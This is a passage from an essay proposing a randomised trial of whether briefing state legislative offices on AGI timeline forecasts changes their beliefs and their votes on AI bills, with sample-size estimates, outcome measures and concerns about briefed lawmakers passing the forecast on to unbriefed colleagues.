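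This result mildly supports the AI 2027 team's decision to write a story, and it doesn't count against Ajeya Cotra's decision not to. But the percentages are relative. If 3% of offices would have clicked anyway, a 34% increase brings that to about 4%. Clicks also show only that an office was exposed to the material.

Legislators differ from survey respondents in ways that could make a forecast's effect on them larger or smaller. They have staff to check a claim, colleagues who will ridicule them for believing it and, sometimes, the power to act on it. They may also hear the same forecast from five people over six months. A campaign of briefings could therefore change legislators' views even if reading one page of text had no effect in an experiment. A shift on an opinion scale is also weak evidence that a legislator would vote differently. Menon and Zhang's respondents became slightly more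 worried without wanting different policies, even though they faced no pressure from a party leader.

Adam Zelizer ran an experiment much closer to real policy decisions. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes working for a caucus in a southern state legislature, where he met about 75 legislators. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each legislator four of them, chosen at random. This let him compare each legislator's positions on the bills he had explained with their positions on the others.

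That design is efficient, but it wouldn't work for testing the effect of a timeline forecast. Briefing a legislator on a road bill doesn't affect their view of a school bill, whereas telling them that AGI may arrive in 2027 will affect their view of every AI bill on the list.

### A trial in state legislatures

A feasible study would randomise whole offices, since staff talk to each other. The researchers would first find offices that want a short course of AI briefings, then randomly assign which briefings each office gets. Half would get a published forecast, with its date, its reasoning and a sceptical reply. The other half would get briefings of the same length on AI policy without any dates. Within each half, half the offices would also see a live demonstration of a current model, which gives the four groups in the table above.

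Drawing lots after offices accept the invitation, rather than before, greatly reduces the number of offices the study needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of offices would co-sponsor a bill on catastrophic AI risk anyway, and that the forecast raises this to 20% among offices that hear it. If the researchers randomised invitations and only 30% of offices turned up, the rate among all invited offices would be 13%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 1,770 offices in each half. If every office had already agreed to attend, about 200 in each half would be enough. Detecting a smaller effect among those offices, from 10% to 15%, would take about 680 in each half. Testing whether the demonstration changes the forecast's effect takes roughly four times as many offices as detecting a main effect of the same size, so the study could detect only a large interaction.

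| Stage | Outcome | When to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Attendance, and who in the office read the material | At each briefing |
| Belief | Dates and probabilities, collected by a separate survey team | After one month and six months |
| Wording | Dates for AGI in speeches, newsletters and bill summaries | Throughout the session |
| Decision | Bills introduced, co-sponsorship, amendments, votes and budget requests | To the end of the session |

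The main outcome should be legislators' decisions, and the researchers should name the eligible bills before the session starts. Public records of those decisions also cover offices that stop answering surveys. The survey questions about beliefs help to explain a result. For example, if legislators' votes change but their forecast dates don't, the briefings may have worked by making the subject respectable.

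The material has to be honest because the participants make laws. Real forecasts differ enough that the researchers don't need to invent dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from spring 2026, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037. A result for Mythos came out near the end of that survey, and similar news would surely come out during a legislative session. Both groups in the trial would see the news, and the researchers could check whether the forecast had more effect afterwards.

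Offices also differ in how much AI they already use. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran an AI-text detector over ten series of American and Chinese government documents. In the American series, the average share of text flagged as AI-written rose from near zero in 2021 to 5% in 2026, though the detector found no sign of AI writing in the White House science office's releases. The researchers should ask about staff AI use before randomly assigning the groups, and balance the groups on it, because using ChatGPT changed the views of Haslberger's volunteers.

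The hardest problem in an experiment that briefs only some lawmakers on a forecast is that they may pass it on to the others. According to the Niskanen Center, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues. If a briefed senator persuades an unbriefed one, both vote the same way and the forecast appears to have had no effect. Researchers could brief nobody in some chambers and compare the offices there with unbriefed offices in chambers where colleagues were briefed. This would require more offices, but it would also measure how much a forecast's influence spreads among colleagues.
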